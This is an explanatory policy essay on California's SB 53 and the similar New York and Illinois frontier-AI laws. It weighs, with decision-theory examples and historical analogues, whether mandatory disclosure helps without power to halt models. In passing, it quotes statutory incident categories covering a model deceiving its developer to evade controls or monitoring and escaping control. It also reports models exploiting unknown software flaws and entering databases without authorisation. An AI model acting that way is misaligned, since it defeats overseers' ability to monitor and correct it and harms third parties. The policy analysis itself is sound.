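# Whether early warning about AI changes outcomes when governments lack the power to act on it

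## What must AI developers tell governments, and what may governments do with it?

Early warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is information that reaches a government or the public before an AI system does harm, or before the harm spreads, in time for somebody to respond. Three US states have passed laws to produce such warnings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Each requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage extreme risks and to report certain dangerous events to a state office. These transparency-only laws let the state penalise false or missing disclosure, but they don't give officials the power to act on a model, meaning legal authority to order its developer to change, delay, restrict or shut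 it down.

Critics say this leaves officials informed but unable to act. Defenders reply that the information helps shape later laws, lawsuits and purchasing decisions. They add that it gives time for defensive preparation, which means reducing the harm a capability can do without restricting the capability, for instance by fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53 as an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California's response is to require developers, who hold much of the technical knowledge, to produce evidence that later policy can use, and to have government bodies check it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also describes an approach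 of disclosure first and rules later. The statute itself provides for rather little checking.

### Frontier models and open weights

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs such as questions into useful outputs. A foundation model is trained on a broad body of data and can do many different tasks; chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models, and legislators worry that they could contribute to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that frontier models are hard to define in law, because a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

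California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and the developer's later refinements. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has started to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

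Computing power is only a proxy for danger. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. For now, the statute requires neither a release report nor an incident report for a very capable model that took less computing power to train, even if a frontier developer made it, though it encourages incident reports.

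Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, which makes the model closed. Others publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can download, copy and alter. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, refuse some of them, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. SB 53 treats both kinds of release as deployment, so a frontier developer that publishes weights must produce the same paperwork as one that sells access.

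The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. If a closed model becomes able to find a certain class of software flaw in March, and a downloadable model can do the same in November, the lag is eight months. A shutdown order, a binding government instruction to stop running a model, could in principle deal with the problem by reaching one company during those months, but not after November. A warning about a closed model is therefore also a forecast of what anybody with enough hardware will soon be able to run.

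### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The year before, he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. The duties below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

Nearly all of them concern catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;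 or evading the control of its developer or user. Falls in share prices do not count as damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere.

Each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, how these assessments affect decisions to release a model or use it heavily in-house, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased weights from theft. The statute sets none of the thresholds, so a company may choose lax ones. It may also loosen its thresholds later if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. It must review the framework at least once a year.

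Frontier developers must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a model, meets the requirement if it contains this material. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so a company can lawfully disclose a model's dangers on the day it releases the model. The report may therefore give no advance warning about that model, though it can still give months of notice about the open-weight models that will follow.

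Reports on internal use are more likely to give early warning, because developers can use a model in-house long before anyone outside sees it. A large frontier developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use to Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule" in writing, and the statute does not require the office's consent to that schedule. Cal OES must keep the summaries confidential from anyone, including its own staff, who lacks a specific need to know.

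Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The standard report includes only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident arose from internal use. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws of this type don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. This makes the report a weaker basis for action, because an official who doubts the company's account may have little other evidence.

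Employees are the remaining channel for warnings. The act covers those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and bring the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. In court, once an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Engineers and salespeople whose jobs fall outside the definition have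 to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition decides how much early warning the state actually receives. It covers four kinds of event:

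- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", provided that it "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the company's controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test meant to provoke such conduct and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

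Every clause except the one on deception requires that somebody has already suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, the theft would not meet the definition, although other governments and companies would want to hear about it early. A model that escaped its developer's control and broke into other companies' computers would not meet it either, as long as it injured nobody, did less than a billion dollars of damage and did not deceive its developer. The 24-hour rule does not cover any additional events, because it applies only to those that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

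The Legislature did include a true early-warning provision: a model's deception of its developer can trigger a report before any harm occurs. But the company first decides whether the deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and a company that honestly concludes it did not doesn't have to report it. According to Ziosi and co-authors, models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered external databases without authorisation. Events like those can fall outside the definition, and the Carnegie report lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs to secure.

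SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, somewhat wider definition, which includes weight theft that causes property damage. This definition affects which employees the law protects but does not expand what the company must report.

### Who may do what with the information

SB 53 distributes its powers as follows:

- Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers file and may review those from members of the public. It may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027 it must also produce a yearly report for the Legislature and governor with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.
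- The attorney general alone may sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity, and only against large frontier developers. The attorney general may also pass on incident and employee reports, and owes the Legislature and governor a yearly anonymised summary of the employee reports.
- Courts may issue injunctions to protect a whistleblower from retaliation.
- The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports are exempt from public records requests, on the ground that they could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.
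- Cities and counties may not write their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not let anyone on that list delay, restrict or halt a model. An official at Cal OES who reads an alarming report can forward it, but the statute does not authorize the office to inspect the developer, demand further documents or order a shutdown. Yet the Legislature found that incident reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Any response beyond forwarding the report must rely on another law. SB 53 leaves other laws intact, adding to existing duties without removing any existing remedy.

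The state therefore has limited authority, although a common complaint is that it has none. A large frontier developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own framework. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with that framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

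The duty to follow one's own framework comes closest to giving the government control over a model. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to sell any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon unless a given safeguard is in place. The law makes that voluntary promise binding, so the attorney general can sue if the company sells such a model without the safeguard. The remedy is still weak, because the suit comes after the release, it yields money but leaves the model on sale, and the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". A company can also limit its obligations by promising little. Frontier developers with too little revenue to count as large have duties too, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

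Violations are also hard to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions, since the state has no routine way to verify compliance. John Bailey takes a more favorable view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute. He argues that compulsory disclosure is the right place to begin when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. These positions are compatible, because the commitments are binding but the state may not find out when a company breaks them.

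### New York and Illinois

New York's law is the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois penalties in the table come from the bill's engrossed text, the version prepared before final passage.

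| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
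| Filing required to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First state report on incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Power to halt a model as too dangerous | None | None | None |

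In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the differences between the California and New York laws minor but meaningful, and stress how similar the laws are. All three states use the same computing threshold, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so New York and Illinois will learn about the same small set of events as California, but sooner. In their findings, New York's legislators repeat California's sentence on what incident reporting allows a government to do, but they promise less, keeping only "monitor" and dropping "assess" and "respond".

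New York gave its office a general power to make rules, which Cal OES lacks. The office may consider requiring further reports or publications, including information about what happened after an incident, so it could close part of the gap that LaRoche describes without new legislation. Cal OES may make rules only to recognise federal reporting requirements as a substitute for California's. A developer that chose a recognised federal route might then not have to send California any incident report, whereas New York would still require a copy at the same time as the federal filing.

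Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the framework and disclosure duties. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the company must give the auditor access to the necessary materials, including unredacted versions. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. This partly answers the objection about verification, but the auditor judges whether a company followed its own rules, so a company with weak rules can pass. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois act to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves buyers to judge the risk, because the act does not let the state declare a model good or bad.

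New York came closer to such a judgement. The version its legislature first passed barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the threshold for such harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act repealed that ban and added nothing similar. New York had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

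The two newer laws, in New York and Illinois, bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of administrative costs. This is closer to registration than licensing, because the statement need only list names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and neither act provides for refusing one because a model is dangerous. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of costs, so a developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 in daily fines.

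## How could a warning matter if nobody can give orders?

If a developer tells Cal OES that a model already on sale could help somebody cause a catastrophe, SB 53 does not require the developer to reduce the danger, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in November 2025. The group calls the law a good first step towards transparency, but wants any federal version to add minimum standards, outside verification and an emergency power, because a government that learns of an imminent catastrophe has to act quickly. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said that it "does a little, not enough".

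SB 53 lets companies describe their safety practices without proving that the practices work, and Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that the law does not stop companies from deploying a model that fails their own tests. The objection is slightly too strong, since the law does hold companies to their own frameworks. The article mainly disputes the theory behind disclosure laws, which is that published information disciplines companies without state intervention because investors and customers leave, shareholders demand reform, and managers fear for the company's reputation. The author does not believe this works for a technology that could cause mass casualties.

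A companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), rates the law against ten principles and never gives it more than "partial". It finds, among other gaps, that the law does not ban dangerous deployments, establish a regulator with binding authority, or require developers to build models that can be shut down. Even transparency is rated only "partial", because the law does not require anyone to check that readers understand what companies disclose.

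Some of the law's supporters share part of this worry. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to the vetoed SB 1047, but notes that large developers must file quarterly summaries of internal risk even when nothing has changed. It warns that these filings could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real dangers unless Cal OES analyses and shares them usefully. Reason concludes that the test of the law will be the value of the information it produces.

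The critique then rests on the principle from decision analysis that information has no value unless it could change a decision. *The Flaw of Averages* describes a workshop for about 50 government intelligence analysts at which one of them made this point. All of them knew what a decision tree was, but only about five had heard of the value of information. By this principle, a developer's warning has no value to the state if no reader can or will do anything differently because of it.

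### Evidence before rules

The main defence comes from the working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, incident reporting and access for outside researchers. Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, the next month based on these recommendations, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

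The group took the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That report described the risk of acting early as the chance that the measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the risk slightly differently, as entrenching interventions that do not work. The change matters for SB 53 because a disclosure law can become entrenched too.

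Disclosure is supposed to ease the dilemma by making the wait shorter and more productive. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a government can use the information to check the AI it buys, judge from developers' safety practices whether more rules are needed, and direct limited enforcement resources to the companies that need attention. Incident reports can also reveal harms that no statute anticipated. An agency may already have the authority to deal with such a harm under a law that never mentions AI. If no agency does, the report has revealed a gap that legislators could fill. On this view, many others besides the office that receives a warning could use it.

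In November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors repeated the argument, drawing on a year's experience. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last, and say California will need a stronger system for evaluating models and must prepare for AI that automates AI research. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this work and the earlier report, so the two do not support the argument independently.

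The defence has two weak points, and its own proponents supply the evidence for both. Their approach is "trust but verify", and Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency alone is insufficient, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding of evidence that was already available. But the legislature removed outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that the final bill also set a much higher bar for reporting incidents than earlier drafts did, which may make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. With both changes, the law generates less evidence than its designers wanted.

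The other weak point is time, because evidence gathered now helps only if somebody uses it while it is still relevant. The working group gives the example of the seat belt. Volvo introduced the modern version in 1959, but the US government didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. The group thinks society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

### What a warning is worth

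Critics and defenders disagree about how much the information is worth, and there is a standard way to calculate that. Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, founded information value theory in 1966, according to *The Value of Information in War*. The value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes because a decision-maker learns something before choosing. When the outcomes are losses, the formula is:

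V = minₐ E(L(a)) − Eₘ( minₐ E(L(a) | m) )

L(a) is the loss from action a, including the cost of the action itself. E is an average weighted by probability, and m is the message. The part before the minus sign is the lowest expected loss the decision-maker can reach without a message. The part after it is the lowest expected loss they can reach after hearing the message, averaged over all possible messages. The result is never negative, is zero if every message leads to the same choice, and cannot exceed the value of perfect information, according to the lecture notes for University of Illinois' *ECE 307*.

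In an invented example, a new AI capability has a 0.2 chance of causing a loss of 100. Preparing for the harm costs 10 and cuts the loss to 60. Halting the model costs 25 and cuts the loss to 5. With no warning, a government official's expected loss is 20 from doing nothing (0.2 × 100), 22 from preparing (10 + 0.2 × 60) and 26 from halting (25 + 0.2 × 5), so doing nothing is best.

A perfect warning comes whenever the harm is on its way and at no other time, so the official responds only when necessary. If the official can only prepare, the expected loss falls to 14, which is 0.2 × (10 + 60). If the official can halt the model, it falls to 6, which is 0.2 × (25 + 5).

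| Situation | Expected loss | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 20 | – |
| Perfect warning, official can only prepare | 14 | 6 |
| Perfect warning, official can halt the model | 6 | 14 |
| Perfect warning, but equivalent models are open and halting achieves nothing | 14 | 6 |
| Warning so late that preparing cuts the loss only to 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Warning that catches half the cases, official can only prepare | 17 | 3 |

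In the late case, preparing costs 10 and saves 10, so the official gains nothing. In the last row, the official prepares in half of the harmful cases (0.1 × 70) and suffers the full loss in the other half (0.1 × 100).

The critics are right that the power to act can add a great deal, since it raises the value of the warning from 6 to 14. But the warning is still worth 6 without that power. In this example, an official who could halt the model but had no warning would leave it running, because halting it blindly would do more harm than good. Decision analysts compare the value of information with the value of control, and O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?* likens the first to hiring a clairvoyant and the second to hiring a wizard who can perform one miracle. Here the wizard is useless without the clairvoyant, so people who want governments to have the power to halt models also have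 a reason to want early warning.

False alarms reduce the advantage of halting over preparing, because a mistaken halt wastes 25 and mistaken preparation wastes 10. Suppose the warning also comes in half of the cases where no harm is coming. Preparing at every alarm then gives an expected loss of 18 and halting at every alarm gives 16, so the advantage of halting shrinks from 8 to 2.

All these figures depend on invented inputs, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. If preparing cut the loss only from 100 to 95, a warning without power would be worthless, as the critics say. The example is useful mainly because it separates the ways a warning can fail.

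### Four conditions

A warning lowers the expected loss only if it arrives in time, somebody believes it, and it reaches a person who can act on it and has a reason to do so.

Whether a warning comes in time depends on the response it calls for. A software company may need days or weeks to fix a flaw, while a legislature may need a year or more to pass a bill, so the same report can reach the company in time but the legislature too late. Similarly, a transparency report that comes too late for the model it describes can still be an early warning about the open-weight models that follow.

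A warning changes an official's decision only if it moves their estimate of the risk across a threshold. In the example, the threshold is 0.25, because preparing costs 10 and saves 40 if the harm occurs. A report that raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.24 therefore doesn't change the decision, even if the report is accurate and the official reads it carefully. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses an imaginary "Cassandra machine", which always predicts correctly, to set an upper limit on what any real test is worth. The Cassandra of Greek myth was always right too, but her warnings were worth nothing because nobody believed her.

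Outsiders have reason to doubt what developers report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that reports are hard to confirm without access to a company's internal models and systems, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, and points to the frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish. This is some comfort, but companies write those frameworks themselves, and a developer in a hurry to release a model has an obvious reason to describe a borderline test result as reassuring.

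People who believe a warning also need some way to act on it. Officials at Cal OES can do little with an incident report except forward it, so its value depends on where it goes next. Bommasani and colleagues consider it crucial that such reports reach agencies with authority and expertise in the relevant field. Even forwarding takes skill, because someone has to recognise which reports matter. In *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, Nebhnani reports the view of David Evan Harris, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, that SB 53's effectiveness will depend on whether the state offices are equipped to evaluate what developers send them. Nebhnani would like those offices to order more testing or mitigation when a report justifies it, but SB 53 gives them no authority to do so.

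The example met the last condition by assuming that the official cares about the whole loss. Suppose instead that the decision-maker pays the full cost of preparing but would suffer only a fifth of the harm. Preparing now saves that person 8 and costs 10, so it is rational to ignore even a perfect warning. AI developers are often in this position, because a delayed release costs them sales while a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "impact gap" in laws on disclosing training data, in which companies can comply fully without changing how they behave, particularly if customers cannot understand the disclosure or have no better product to switch to. Several of these researchers also helped make the case for disclosure by working on the California report.

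### Who could act on a warning

All four conditions have to hold for the same person, but one such person can be enough. A warning could change what happens by five main routes.

A warning can matter most directly by changing what developers themselves do. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In May, without any official ordering it to, the company added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were necessary. Bommasani and colleagues, who recount both statements, hope that disclosure combined with verification will start a "race to the top" in which a company with poor safety practices stands out. In Anthropic's case, publishing the results may have mattered less than running the tests, since the company would have known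 the results anyway. But the February statement let outsiders see whether the company acted on its warning.

Legislators can respond by passing new laws, including laws that give governments the power they lack. The evidence dilemma mainly concerns this route, which is also the slowest.

Courts can use disclosures as evidence that a developer knew of a danger or broke a promise. Unlike Cal OES, a judge can award damages or issue an injunction under other laws. But the risk of being sued can also lead companies to disclose less. Shen and colleagues observe that complying with California's law on training data can expose a company to copyright or privacy suits, so a company may find it safer to break the disclosure law and accept the smaller penalty. Companies could be tempted to withhold frank safety reports for the same reason.

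Purchasing gives governments leverage even without regulatory power, since an agency can refuse to buy a model or demand safeguards in the contract. The strength of that leverage depends on how much the developer wants the government as a customer.

Unlike the other routes, defensive preparation needs nothing from the developer after the warning. A hospital can repair its software and a laboratory can screen its orders whether or not the model stays on sale. In the worked example, this is the response that keeps its value of 6 after equivalent models become open.

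### Could disclosure make things worse?

The rule that information never has negative value applies to a single person who reasons correctly and whose learning does not affect how others behave. Many people will read the information a disclosure law makes public, and some will draw the wrong conclusion. The law may also change what legislators do next. So it could in principle leave people worse off than having no law.

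One way a warning could matter is by giving false reassurance. *California's Disclosure Gambit* says that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have created an appearance of oversight. Employees may be especially exposed to this. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law covers and weakened its safeguards. An engineer who has heard that California protects AI whistleblowers and speaks up without being covered could be worse off than one who never heard of the law.

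A warning system can do damage if people take the absence of a warning as proof of safety. If the chance of harm in the invented example is raised to 0.3, preparing without any warning gives an expected loss of 28, against 30 for doing nothing. If a system then catches one harmful case in ten, and people stop preparing whenever it gives no warning, the expected loss rises from 28 to 29.1. With these numbers, a system has to catch more than about 22 percent of harmful cases before waiting for a warning is better than always preparing. SB 53 defines a reportable incident so narrowly that an absence of reports is little evidence of safety, and officials would need to say so plainly in their yearly summaries.

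Bommasani and colleagues anticipated this objection, which they call "transparency washing", the pursuit of transparency without substantive change. They reply that public disclosure lets journalists, academics and campaigners put pressure on companies alongside the government, and that the state should plan in advance how it will analyse the information and use it in decisions. This reply works fairly well for frameworks and transparency reports, but it does not cover incident reports and internal-use summaries, because the public cannot see them. SB 53 also contains no plan for responding to an alarming report or summary.

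A weak law may also take the place of a strong one. Nebhnani asks whether disclosure rules will lead to stronger ones or become the most that governments require, and people worry about the precedent of tobacco. The first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required a single line on the pack saying that smoking may be hazardous. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. They add that weak federal regulation then overrode stronger efforts by the states.

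The strength of this objection depends on what would have happened without the disclosure law. In the original example, the expected loss is 20 with no law, 14 with a disclosure law and perfect warnings, and 6 with a law that adds a power to halt. Even if passing the disclosure law ruled out the stronger one for good, holding out for the stronger law would give a lower expected loss only if it had more than a 3 in 7 chance of passing, or about 43 percent. The chance in California looked lower than that in 2025. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models that failed safety tests and required developers to build in a way to shut them down. Stanford Law School's gap analysis criticizes SB 53 but describes it as what the state's political process would accept. Reason Foundation even expects stronger laws to become more likely if SB 53 disappoints, because routine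 filings that reveal nothing could push legislators towards heavier regulation.

New York is a harder case for defenders of early warning. Singer and Phillips-Robins predicted in October 2025 that California's SB 53 would help supporters of New York's bill, who could now argue that their state should at least match California. New York did roughly match it, but only after dropping a ban on unreasonably dangerous models that its legislature had already passed. California's example may have limited how strict New York's law became, although industry lobbying could explain the retreat equally well.

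The danger is greatest where a disclosure law would override stronger existing rules, because the expected loss would then rise from 6 to 14 with no offsetting gain. It is also greater for a federal law than for a California one. ARI notes that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably update SB 53 when needed, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree that it should.

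## What happened in other fields where warnings carried no orders?

Governments have relied on disclosure and warnings for decades, in fields from food hygiene to famine relief, and researchers have measured some of the results. In many of the best-studied cases, unlike under SB 53, a regulator could also give orders, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the information alone.

### Disclosure that changes the discloser

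*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, gives an influential account of how publishing facts improves companies' behaviour. People must first use the facts in decisions they already make, such as where to eat or which shares to buy. Enough of them must then choose differently, and the company must notice and find that improving costs less than losing them. Facts that reach people after they have chosen, or in a form they can't use, have no effect.

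Restaurant hygiene grades fit this account unusually well, because a diner can see the letter on the door and go elsewhere. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and reported in 2003 that grading had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. For years, their study was a standard example of disclosure working.

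Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reexamined the question with more data and concluded that the finding does not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began, so hospital admissions there were likely to fall afterwards whatever the county did. The researchers also ran a placebo test and found the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The original analysis had also left out the most common foodborne pathogen after salmonella.

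Their statistical objection applies beyond this outbreak. A few outbreaks account for the vast majority of hospital admissions, so a study covering only a few years will often find an effect that isn't real. Ho and colleagues also tried designs that avoid such false positives, but these could not detect even a substantial benefit. We therefore can't tell from the hospital data whether the grades prevented a good deal of illness or none.

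Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They found that admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. The Los Angeles rule might have led restaurants in neighbouring counties to improve, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation for this pattern.

There is better evidence that grades change what customers intend to do. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, which began showing the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions fell by 12 percent for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9 percent, and a restaurant that received one alert was less likely to receive a second. Fung, Graham and Weil would predict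 this, because Yelp showed people the scores while they were choosing a restaurant.

The grades can lose meaning. *Fudging the Nudge*, an analysis of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems with grading in practice. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, these included grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York. Those grades at least came from public inspectors, whereas under SB 53 AI developers assess themselves and share no common scale.

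AI customers also have less reason than diners to heed a warning. A diner who avoids a dirty kitchen protects her own health, while a business that rejects a risky coding assistant mostly protects strangers from a remote catastrophe. And the Los Angeles health department could close a restaurant that was bad enough, so restaurant hygiene never depended on the posted letter grades alone.

Laws on data breaches resemble SB 53 more closely, because they make companies report their own failures. They require a company to tell people when their personal information has been lost or stolen. California's, in force since 2003, was the first in the United States. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The estimate is based on reports of identity theft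 to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and on differences in when states passed the laws.

That effect is modest and not well established. An earlier draft, discussed in Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, used data up to 2007 and put the reduction at just 2 percent. The data also depend on victims filing reports. A breach letter may lead people to discover and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still considers the question "far from settled". All states now have such a law, so researchers can no longer compare states with and without one.

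Regulators were also involved in data breach notification, to varying degrees. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* introduces later work by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari, who objects that scholars have treated these laws as if they only informed consumers. Some of the laws also require companies to notify regulators or credit agencies, and they differ in whether the state or private citizens can enforce them.

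The laws also had an advantage over SB 53, because the person who received the letter could cancel a card or freeze a credit file. SB 53's incident reports are confidential, so people who might protect themselves hear of a danger only if an official tells them.

The most encouraging study of disclosure concerns mines. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so any improvement came from putting them where investors would see them.

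Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, who published their final version in 2017, compared mines owned by registered companies with other mines. The new disclosures were associated with a fall of about 11 percent in both safety citations and injuries. Productivity also appeared to decline, which suggests that some of the extra safety came from owners accepting lower output. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* gives slightly different figures from a working paper on 151 owners, which found 11 percent fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13 percent fewer injuries.

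Investors seem to have been the reason. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the paper, found that a company lost 0.39 percent of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent-danger order, an inspector's instruction to get miners out of a dangerous area. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million.

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* takes these results as a sign that the approach is working. But registered companies may have had other reasons to improve. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010, and large listed owners probably faced more scrutiny afterwards than small private ones, a difference that comparing the two groups doesn't remove.

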